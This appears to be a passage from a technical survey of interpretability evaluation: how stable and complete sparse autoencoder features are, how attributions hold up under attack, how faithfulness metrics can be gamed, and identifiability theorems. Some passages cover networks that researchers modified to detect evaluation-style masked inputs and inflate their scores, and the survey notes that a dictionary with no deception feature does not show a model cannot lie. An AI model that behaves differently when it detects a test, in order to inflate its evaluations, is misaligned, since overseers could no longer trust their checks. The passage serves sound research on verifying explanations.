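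Two dictionaries of the same size can also have exactly the same average error and sparsity. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with all times equally common. Rotating the whole autoencoder within the plane of the circle changes neither average, so infinitely many dictionaries are equally good by these measures. Real activations are less symmetrical, but Leask and colleagues cite a study that found that a group of GPT-2 latents for the days of the week traces out a cycle.

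A more basic problem is that the objective depends only on the activations of one layer, not on what later layers do with them. Two networks with identical activations at that layer would produce the same loss for every dictionary, even if their later computations were completely different. This training therefore cannot determine whether the model uses a feature.

Calling a latent "the model's concept of X" requires several assumptions beyond a low loss:

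- There is one recoverable basis, meaning a particular set of directions that any successful run should find.
- The features do not split further into simpler ones.
- Each feature has one meaning.
- The dictionary leaves out nothing relevant.

Some theorems guarantee that a method recovers hidden variables, but only if the data meet additional assumptions. Researchers can check whether these assumptions are plausible for standard sparse autoencoders by comparing dictionaries of different sizes or from different training runs.

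### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They compared latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 (about 43%) had no counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary with a similarity of at least 0.7.

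One of these new latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the closest latents in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, a larger gap than for the bigger autoencoder (2.52 and 2.23). Adding all the new latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. So the smaller dictionary had missed some information entirely, rather than just represented it more coarsely.

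A dictionary of 768 latents is too small, as expected, but these experiments give no sign that a larger one would be complete. The error kept falling as the dictionary grew, down to 1.14 at 98,304 latents, while the average number of active latents stayed at around 40.

Making a dictionary larger also makes it harder to claim that its features are simple. Earlier work had found that latents split as dictionaries grew. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues also found that some latents in larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one at once, much as a latent for "blue square" combines blue and square.

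They trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary to take such combinations apart. It expressed each direction as a combination of about four out of 2,304 simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein decomposed into directions associated with scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. They then gave a language model descriptions of a direction's parts and asked it to pick that direction out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

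This is good evidence that many latents are composite. It does not show that the parts are the true units, because the meta-SAE has the same kind of objective as the autoencoder it takes apart and captured only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues accept that their methods do not find true units and are unsure whether such units exist. The assumption that each feature has one meaning is also in doubt. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden cases of latents that have several meanings and of latents that duplicate each other.

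### Different seeds

If there were one recoverable basis, retraining should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired the latents of two dictionaries using an algorithm that maximizes average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

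Autoencoders trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents for a layer of Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, using 131,000. Training more autoencoders reduced the fraction of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

The unmatched latents had worse descriptions on average, so some were probably noise, but others were easy to interpret. For example, one run produced a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its best match in another run was nearly unrelated to it, with a similarity of 0.10.

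Leask and colleagues found much better agreement, with 94% of latents having a counterpart in another dictionary of the same size. This could be because their dictionaries were mostly smaller and used a penalty on the sum of the latents instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose found that both differences make dictionaries more consistent, as does longer training. The instability therefore comes partly from design choices.

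Consistent results across runs would not show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. In the example of coloured shapes, every run with nine latents might find the same nine combinations, even though the network was not built from those combinations. Dictionaries can also agree because they were trained from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, shared a seed, and they warn that another study's success in matching features across its layers probably depended on this. Reproducibility still seems to be a problem in more recent work. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

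### How researchers score descriptions

Nobody can label 100,000 latents by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. They collect passages on which a latent is active, ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common, and then test whether the description predicts the latent's activity. There are several ways to run the test:

- In simulation scoring, a language model uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on each word, and the score is the correlation with its real activity.
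- In detection scoring, the language model sees whole passages and picks out those on which the latent should be active.
- In fuzzing, someone has marked certain words in each passage, and the language model decides whether the marks are on words that activate the latent.

Paulo and Belrose used detection scoring with 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each latent, and the average score was 0.72 out of 1.

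A description can score highly even if it is too broad. For example, the latent for country names in Supreme Court citations might be described as just "legal text". The description is right about all the active passages, because they are all legal. If the inactive passages are a random sample and one in a hundred is legal, the description is wrong about only 1% of them. Its score is almost perfect, even though it also fits many other latents. Choosing inactive passages from other legal documents would reveal the mistake.

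Even a precise description specifies only when a latent is active. Joshi and colleagues place such descriptions on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, because predicting when a feature is active does not confirm that it has any causal role in the model.

### Features in random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether good descriptions are at least a sign that the model learned something. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Some copies had Pythia's weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and some of these copies kept the trained word vectors. Another control used the trained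 model but gave a word a new random vector every time it appeared, so there was nothing consistent to find.

They then scored the descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder, mainly by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction error was also often similar. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that these scores distinguish trained networks from random ones.

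A likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own vector and passes on a scrambled version of it. An autoencoder can then find a direction that is active for one word. The description "active on the word *however*" would be correct and should score highly, but that score would not show that the network had learned a concept.

Heap and colleagues tested whether the features differed in kind by using entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. A latent that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there are more abstract. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. So the autoencoders found something different in trained networks that the usual scores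 did not show. But entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, since the control with inconsistent word vectors also had high entropy.

The experiment covers one family of models and one dataset of ordinary text, so the result may not extend to other kinds of data. A study of networks trained on chess games found that sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

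### Useful features that are not unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be mistaken for a full list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. This is reasonable because a latent that detects spam in new messages is a working spam detector, even if training with another seed would have produced a different one.

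Leask and colleagues tested detection by training classifiers on a single latent for tasks in eight datasets, such as judging the sentiment of product reviews. The best dictionary size depended on the dataset. They also removed the latents most relevant to one category and checked whether a probe for that category became less accurate while probes for other categories did not. These results did not rise or fall steadily with dictionary size. Both tests give some support to the pragmatic approach, although the second measures the effect on probes and not on what the model writes.

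Steering experiments, in which a researcher changes a latent's value to influence the output, also provide some evidence. In a 2024 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov reports that sparse autoencoder features worked as well on the indirect-object task as features found with labelled examples. Joshi and colleagues mention a more striking case that didn't involve sparse autoencoders, in which concepts extracted from a neural network improved the play of chess grandmasters. Those concepts were useful even if they were not the only way to describe the network.

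Even useful features need testing for their intended use, because their labels can be misleading. A latent may seem to detect words beginning with L but stay inactive on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate latent for that word, a problem known as feature absorption. Someone who relied on the label would unexpectedly miss such words, but a test on labelled words would reveal the gaps.

The pragmatic defence does not cover claims about what a model lacks. Some researchers hoped that listing all of a model's features would let them verify that it will never lie. That requires a complete dictionary, and success at detection or steering is not evidence that a dictionary is complete. If about a third of the latents in one dictionary are missing from eight others trained on the same data, failing to find a deception feature in a single dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none.

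## Does robustness or resistance to gaming show that an explanation is correct?

Retraining a sparse autoencoder with another seed produced different features, and resampling the prompts produced different circuits. It is reasonable to distrust an explanation that changes so easily, though it may still be correct. An explanation can also be wrong even if it is stable and nobody has managed to manipulate it.

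A claim of robustness has to specify what may vary:

- Input robustness: the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly.
- Model robustness: the explanation changes little when someone alters the network without altering its predictions on ordinary inputs.
- Scoring robustness: the verdict on the explanation stays the same under other reasonable ways of scoring it, and nobody can raise its score without making it more accurate. If somebody can, the score is gameable.

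Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure input robustness by max-sensitivity. Write $\phi(f, x)$ for the list of attribution scores that a method gives for network $f$ on input $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{SENS}(\phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \big\|\phi(f, y) - \phi(f, x)\big\|$$

This is the largest change in the scores when the input moves by a distance of at most $r$. A low value covers only movements within that distance, as measured by the chosen metric. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change almost every pixel value, so the shifted photograph may lie far outside the radius even though it looks the same. A low value also doesn't cover changes to the network or to the settings that different analysts might choose. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a preprint, varies those settings for circuits.

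### Stable but empty, correct but unstable

Suppose a method gives every pixel a score of 1 for every image and network. Its max-sensitivity is zero for every $r$, the best possible value, but its scores contain no information about the network. Yeh and colleagues call this a "vacuous constant explanation". Scores that stay constant across inputs are sometimes correct. A common attribution method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes, and the gradient of a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$ is $w$ everywhere. Max-sensitivity is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish correct constant scores from uninformative ones.

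An attribution can also be very unstable and still be exactly right about the slope at each point. The function $f(x) = 0.01 \sin(10{,}000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its exact gradient, $100\cos(10{,}000x)$, reaches 100 and changes sign about every 0.0003. Moving the input from 0 to 0.00032 changes the gradient from 100 to about −100.

One could object that nobody wants to know the slope of such a function. Yeh and colleagues have a separate measure for this, called infidelity, which checks how well the scores predict the effect of a chosen range of changes $I$ to the input:

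$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

At $x = 0$, if $I$ is 0.00001, the gradient predicts an output change of 0.001, and the actual change is 0.000998. If $I$ is 0.1, the gradient predicts a change of 10, and the actual change is about 0.008. A score of zero would predict the second change much better and the first one worse. So even the exact gradient is correct only for small changes. The choice of changes also determines what infidelity tests. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, Gaussian noise tests robustness to noise, while changing only a few features at a time tests the effect of removing them.

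Robustness and faithfulness can improve together. Yeh and colleagues averaged attributions over nearby inputs, which lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments. In the example, the average slope between −0.1 and 0.1 is about 0.08, which predicts the large change well. But averaging also changes the estimand, and 0.08 is far from the slope at zero. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that pursuing stability without limit leads to the constant explanation.

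### Fragile attributions in image classifiers

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found this kind of instability in real networks. They tested three attribution methods on 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly: the plain gradient, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a baseline, a reference image such as a plain black one) and DeepLIFT (which traces differences from a baseline back through the layers). They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. For all three methods, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

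Deliberately chosen changes of the same size altered the explanations more. In one photograph of a truck, such a change moved the explanation's emphasis to a cloud above the truck, although the classifier still labelled the photograph correctly. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. Influence functions were also fragile. In a classifier of roses and sunflowers, a deliberate change to the test image left, on average, only two of the five most influential training images in the top five.

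Part of the cause is curvature. If the input changes by a small $\delta$, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is now the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. For a linear function, $H$ is zero. The simplest curved example in the paper is $S(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, where the scores change by the fraction

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

Changing every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign makes $w \cdot \delta$ equal to $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the weights are equal in size and $w$ has length 1, $\sum_i |w_i|$ is the square root of the number of input values, which is about 390 for an ordinary colour image with 150,000 values. Many changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large one. However, this example accounts only for changes in the size of the scores. The fraction is the same for every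 pixel, so their ranking does not change, and the rearranged rankings in the experiments must come from more complicated networks.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient is correct at both the original image and the altered one, and that the difference between the two gradients reflects the network's own fragility. They do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual robustness scores therefore mix the weaknesses of the attribution method with those of the network. They propose comparing attributions only between inputs that are close together and produce similar outputs for the predicted class.

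This removes some unfair comparisons, but not all of them. In the sine example, the inputs 0 and 0.000314 are close together and both give outputs of essentially zero, yet the correct slopes are 100 and −100. A method that reports these slopes accurately would still get a poor score.

### What a certificate guarantees

Failing to find a damaging change does not prove that none exists. Some methods therefore come with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, can certify any attribution method for images, as follows:

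1. Add random noise to the image 100 times and compute the attribution for each noisy copy.
2. In each copy, mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if the samples show, with statistical confidence, that it would get the same mark in more than 75% of noisy copies. Otherwise, abstain.

With 99.9% confidence, the marks on the certified pixels will then stay the same under any change to the image within a Euclidean distance of about 0.10. This is the noise level, 0.15, multiplied by the 75th percentile of a standard normal distribution, 0.674.

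The guarantee applies to the marks that win the vote over noisy copies, not to the attribution a user would normally compute. The certified distance is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values in one of these images by the amount Ghorbani and colleagues used moves the image by about 12, or 120 times the certified distance.

Anani and colleagues' experiments also include real counterparts of the constant explanation and the sine function. The researchers measured the share of pixels they could certify for each of 12 attribution methods. They also put four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured how many of the pixels certified as important for one class fell inside the correct image. In the final layer of one network, the plain gradient and a variant called guided backpropagation produced almost the same grid-like pattern regardless of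 the image. These patterns were among the easiest to certify, but they located the correct image no better than chance. At the input layer, the plain gradient located the correct image best, although almost none of its pixels could be certified.

Location is only a rough test of correctness, because a network may use parts of the other three images. Still, it shows that the certification rate measures something else. A method can do well on both, as RISE did by hiding random parts of the image and averaging the effects.

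Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify a different property. They treat an explanation as a set of features that is enough for the network to make its prediction with everything else masked, and ask whether the prediction stays the same when up to $r$ more features are revealed. In one example, the network classified a photograph as "loggerhead sea turtle" from only the patches that LIME selected, but revealing three more changed the answer to "coral reef".

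Earlier stability certificates required a smoothed classifier, which averages its predictions over many masked copies of the input. Their guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, not the original, which is usually more accurate, and they tend to understate how stable an explanation is. Jin and colleagues instead reveal random sets of extra features to the original network and count how often the prediction stays the same. By their formula, if it stays the same in all of 59 random additions, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of such additions would change it. This helps estimate typical behaviour, but an adversary would look for the additions that do change the prediction. An explanation that selects every feature is perfectly stable because there are no features left to reveal.

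Researchers can also train a network so that its attributions are harder to change. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) reports that, on a set of census records called Adult, 87.6% of the eight features with the largest gradients stayed in the top eight after an attack on an ordinary network, compared with 97.5% for the best version of the new training method. For integrated gradients, however, the same training lowered the figure from 71.8% to 57.3%. Training for one kind of stability can thus reduce another. It also produces a different network, so the more stable attribution does not explain the original network.

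Stabilising an existing attribution avoids that problem but may make it less accurate. The procedure in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) slightly lowered the faithfulness of some attributions on the usual metrics but raised it on "robust" metrics that the paper introduced. Robust predictions also don't guarantee faithful explanations. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) selected image classifiers that coped well when misleading shortcuts in the data changed, and found that their explanations were not consistently more faithful. The effect depended on the architecture and the attribution method.

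### What ordinary predictions leave open

Many attributions depend on how a network behaves on inputs unlike any real data, and its predictions on real data do not determine this. Suppose two agencies record each loan applicant's salary, and their records, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always agree. Consider the functions

$$f_c(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

For every real applicant, the output is the salary, whatever the value of $c$. But the gradient is $(1 + c,\, -c)$. With $c = 0$, all the credit goes to the first record, and with $c = -1$, all of it goes to the second. With $c = 10$, the scores are 11 and −10. Each gradient is correct for its own function. The functions differ only where the two records disagree, which never happens in the data. Removing a feature by setting it to zero has the same problem, since it creates an applicant with one normal salary record and one of zero.

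*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which researchers altered a model's explanations without changing its ordinary predictions.

Demanding complete model robustness in response would be a mistake, because an explanation of how a network works inside should sometimes differ between networks that make the same predictions. An explanation that stayed the same for every network with the same ordinary predictions could depend only on those predictions. It would have to be identical for the two-pathway network and for a network that contains only $A$, since both copy the input to the output.

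### Scores that rise without a better explanation

The same gap between real and artificial inputs affects the scores that researchers use to evaluate explanations. Two common ones apply to explanations that highlight words in a text. If $p(\cdot)$ is the network's confidence in its original prediction, $x$ the full text and $e$ the highlighted words, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(e) - p(x), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus e)$$

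Higher scores are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is high if the highlighted words are enough for the prediction, and comprehensiveness is high if removing them weakens the prediction.

The two can disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose a network is 90% confident that the review "great, not bad" is positive, and its confidence on parts of the review is as follows:

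| Highlighted word | Confidence with only this word | Confidence without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

"Great" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it is enough by itself, but "not" is better by comprehensiveness, because deleting it leaves "great, bad". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in the preprint *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves some choices open, so anyone who picks a score has to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

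Hsia and colleagues show that a high score can be misleading even after that choice. A text with most of its words deleted looks very different from an ordinary text, so a network can treat the two differently. The researchers modified networks to do this without changing their predictions or explanations for ordinary film reviews. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention. For randomly highlighted words, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best attribution method scored on an unmodified network. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can add up to 1 at most, and one of the modified networks reached that maximum on another dataset.

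The scores are accurate in the sense that the modified networks do lose confidence when those words are missing. But they lose it because they detect when they are being tested, and there is no basis for calling a random set of words the reason for a prediction. The experiment shows that a high score is not enough to establish that an explanation is faithful. It doesn't show that published scores are wrong, because ordinary networks are not built this way.

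One remedy is to train the model on masked texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts masking as a valid test only if the model saw masked contexts during training. Masked texts are then much less unfamiliar to the model, but the test can still be gamed in some ways, as a second experiment by Hsia and colleagues illustrates.

That experiment concerns explanations that leak the answer. Suppose one part of a system selects words from a film review and a second part classifies the review from those words alone. The first part could select a full stop whenever the review is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The second part would then always recover the first part's classification, even though neither punctuation mark is evidence of what the reviewer thought. A metric called EVAL-X is meant to detect this by using a separate evaluator trained to classify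 randomly masked texts. Because this training doesn't teach the evaluator the punctuation code, it should classify reviews poorly from the selected words.

Hsia and colleagues took the network's prediction for each review and selected the words in that review most strongly associated with the predicted label in the training data. They used no other information about the network, so the selected words could not reveal how it had reached its prediction. With one word per review, the evaluator was right only 61.5% of the time, and the selection failed the metric. With 10 words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, which counted as a pass because it was within 10% of the network's own 92.5%. With 100 words, it nearly matched the network. The metric therefore tests whether the selected words support the label, which they can do even if the network did not rely on them.

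Such problems can arise without anyone cheating. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that a score may track quality well among existing methods but stop doing so once researchers develop new methods mainly to raise the score.

### Successful and failed attacks

A successful attack refutes a general claim, such as the claim that no imperceptible change to an image will alter its attribution, or that only faithful explanations score above 0.8. But even if someone can shift an attribution's emphasis from a truck to a cloud by altering the photograph, the attribution for the original photograph may still be correct.

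A failed attack is less conclusive than a successful one, because the search may have been too weak or a different kind of change might have worked. A robustness certificate can rule out that a stronger search would have succeeded within the certified radius, but the explanation may be wrong even if no change of any kind would alter it.

In the position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, arguing that robust, reproducible interpretations may ultimately turn out to be faithful. They imagine a translation model that uses the masculine form for a doctor because a certain neuron is active. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", and only one of these readings suggests that the model is biased. Testing the neuron on sentences about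 female doctors and about men who are not doctors would help to settle the question.

This is a good test because the two readings make different predictions about the new sentences. Repeating the original test on a thousand more male doctors would have produced a stable result without showing which reading was correct. The kind of robustness that Lee and colleagues want therefore already includes much of what identification requires.

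Robustness is still worth having when someone has a reason to mislead. In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues note that ambiguity in such explanations can let a provider select ones that are hard to contest. If a lender could also change the stated reasons without changing any decision, a regulator who checked only the decisions would not notice. Robustness to such changes would make this harder, so a regulator could reasonably ask for it. The regulator would still have to check the reasons themselves, since a lender that told every rejected applicant "insufficient income" would pass any stability test.

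## What does an identification result prove, and which of its assumptions can be tested?

A robustness guarantee concerns whether an explanation would change. An identification result concerns whether a different explanation would have fitted the evidence equally well. It is a theorem with three parts: some assumptions, a kind of evidence, and an equivalence class. If the assumptions hold, any two explanations that fit the evidence perfectly belong to the same class. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, write this as

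$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta \sim \theta'$$

where $\theta \sim \theta'$ means that the two differ only in ways the theorem permits, such as the order in which they list the same features.

Proving an identification theorem does not show that its assumptions hold for any particular network. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data, which no real training run achieves.

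### Rotating two Gaussian variables

Suppose a layer of a language model holds two numbers for each text: $s_1$ for how formal it is and $s_2$ for how positive it is. Both are Gaussian (normally distributed) with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

We could call $u_1$ "formal praise" and $u_2$ "formal criticism". Each has variance $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$. Because $u_1$ and $u_2$ are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies that they are independent, so they have the same joint distribution as $s_1$ and $s_2$.

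The same is true of any rotation $U$. If the observed activations are $x = Us$, their density is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\|U^\top x\|^2\right) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\|x\|^2\right)$$

The rotation drops out because it does not change lengths, so no amount of data can recover the original axes. A very formal, neutral text has coordinates $s = (2, 0)$ before the rotation and $u = (1.41, 1.41)$ after it, so the two descriptions differ even in the number of active features.

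Non-Gaussian variables can break this symmetry. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are instead uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, which also gives them a variance of 1. Plotted against each other, they fill a square, and the rotation turns the square into a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner, where $u_1$ is at its maximum, $u_2$ has to be 0, but where $u_1 = 0$, $u_2$ can be anything from about −2.45 to 2.45. The rotated variables still have zero covariance, but they are no longer independent, so anyone looking for independent variables can reject them.

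This is the basis of independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals. Mixing independent variables tends to make them more Gaussian. Here, the average fourth power is 1.8 for each original variable, 2.4 for each rotated one, and 3 for a Gaussian. ICA can therefore recover the originals by looking for the least Gaussian directions, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023). If the mixing is linear and invertible and the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, the only ambiguity left is their order, sign and scale.

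### Why unrestricted mixing defeats recovery

That argument fails if the mixing can be non-linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; full version 1999) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted.

Given data on people's heights and weights, we cannot use independence alone to determine whether height or weight was an original source. If we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the percentile is independent of height, because at every height it is spread evenly from 0 to 100. We can also reconstruct the original data from height and this percentile. But we could equally keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd,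 since any observed variable could count as an independent component.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result that for any two or more independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on all the old ones but the joint distribution stays the same. A representation is disentangled if each of its dimensions follows one underlying factor, such as the colour or position of an object in an image. One way to mix the factors is to convert each to its percentile, convert the percentiles to Gaussian values, rotate by 45 degrees, and undo the two conversions. This works even for the uniform variables above, although rotating them directly by 45 degrees would change their joint distribution. A method that uses only the data therefore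 can't determine whether the old or the new factors produced them.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Their theorem rules out a method that works for every possible source of data, but they do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because real data may have structure that the theorem does not take into account.

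Autoencoders have the same problem. For any invertible function $a$, the encoder $a^{-1} \circ r$ and decoder $q \circ a$ reconstruct the data exactly as well as the encoder $r$ and decoder $q$. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that a low reconstruction error therefore can't establish what an individual latent means.

### Recovery with extra information

Researchers can get a positive result by restricting the mixing, as linear ICA does, or by collecting more informative data. Khemakhem and colleagues take the second approach, assuming that researchers also observe something about each data point, such as its class label or time of recording, and that the distribution of the hidden variables changes with this extra information.

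The rotation example shows why this helps. Suppose formality and positivity are Gaussian with variance 1 in news articles, but formality has variance 4 in online reviews. In reviews, the covariance of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is then $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$, so "formal praise" and "formal criticism" are no longer independent, and we can reject them. If only the averages differed between articles and reviews, the rotated variables would be independent in both, and the ambiguity would remain. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this case is a real exception.

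Their theorem also covers non-linear mixing, provided that different hidden values always produce different data before any noise is added. The hidden variables must be independent within each condition, and their distributions must belong to a certain broad family. With $n$ variables described by $k$ parameters each, the theorem requires $nk + 1$ conditions in which the parameters vary in sufficiently different ways. Five Gaussian variables whose means and variances both change therefore require 11 conditions. Under some further assumptions, the only remaining ambiguity is the order of the variables and a separate rescaling or reshaping of each one.

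They tested this on simulated data with five hidden variables and 40 conditions. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average correlation between each recovered variable and the true variable it is paired with. Their method scored above 0.95, while three methods that did not use the conditions failed to recover the variables.

Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed in the published paper that the theorem held for discrete data, but they later found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible with discrete data.

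### A theorem for language models

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves a recovery result for language models. A sparse shift autoencoder is trained on the differences between the activations for two texts, instead of on the activations themselves. In one example, the texts are "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which each express five concepts but differ in only three.

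Let $c$ be the list of concept values for a text and $z$ the model's final-layer activations. Let $S$ be the set of concepts that change in a given pair, and $V$ the set of all concepts that change in at least some pairs. Write $\delta^c$ and $\delta^z$ for the changes in concepts and activations. The theorem assumes:

1. Linearity: $z = Ac$ for some fixed matrix $A$, so that $\delta^z = A_V\,\delta^c_V$, where $A_V$ contains the columns of $A$ for the concepts in $V$.
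2. Injectivity: different concept changes always produce different activation changes. This requires at least as many activation dimensions as there are concepts in $V$.
3. Span: the concept changes in the data cover all $|V|$ dimensions.
4. Diversity: for every two concepts in $V$, some pairs change the first but not the second, and some change the second but not the first. Within each set $S$, the sizes of the changes also vary continuously and in no fixed relation to each other.

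The autoencoder has a linear encoder $r$ and a linear decoder $q$, with one latent for each concept in $V$. Training solves

$$\min_{r,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^z - q(r(\delta^z))\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\|r(\delta^z)\|_0 \le \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^c_V\|_0$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. The constraint allows no more active latents, on average, than there are real concept changes. Under these assumptions, every solution satisfies

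$$q = A_V D P$$

where $D$ rescales the columns and $P$ reorders them. Each column of the decoder is therefore the true direction of one concept, up to scale. Adding it to the activations has the same effect on them as changing that concept alone.

The proof first shows that every optimal solution reconstructs every difference perfectly, because the correct solution does. Together with the first three assumptions, this then implies $q = A_V L$ for some invertible matrix $L$, so the learned latents are at worst a linear mixture of the true changes.

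Sparsity then rules out the mixtures. A latent that combines several concepts is active whenever any of them changes. Since $L$ is invertible, each latent can be matched with a different concept that it contains, so it is active at least as often as that concept changes. The sparsity constraint allows no more activity than this, so each latent must be inactive in every pair where its matched concept stays the same. But by the diversity assumption, every other concept changes in some of those pairs, so the latent cannot contain any other concept.

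### When two concepts always change together

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues illustrate how the guarantee can fail when every pair of texts that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, and vice versa. Let the changes in sentiment and topic be $a$ and $b$. The correct code $(a, b)$ and the code $(a + b,\, a - b)$ both give perfect reconstruction, and they are equally sparse except in the rare cases where an entry is zero. Increasing the first latent of the second code by 1 changes both sentiment and topic by one half, so someone who used it to make a model's output more positive would also change the topic.

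Adding pairs that change only the topic would identify the topic direction. The sentiment direction could still contain any amount of topic, because no pair in the data changes sentiment alone. Identifying the sentiment direction would also require pairs that change only sentiment.

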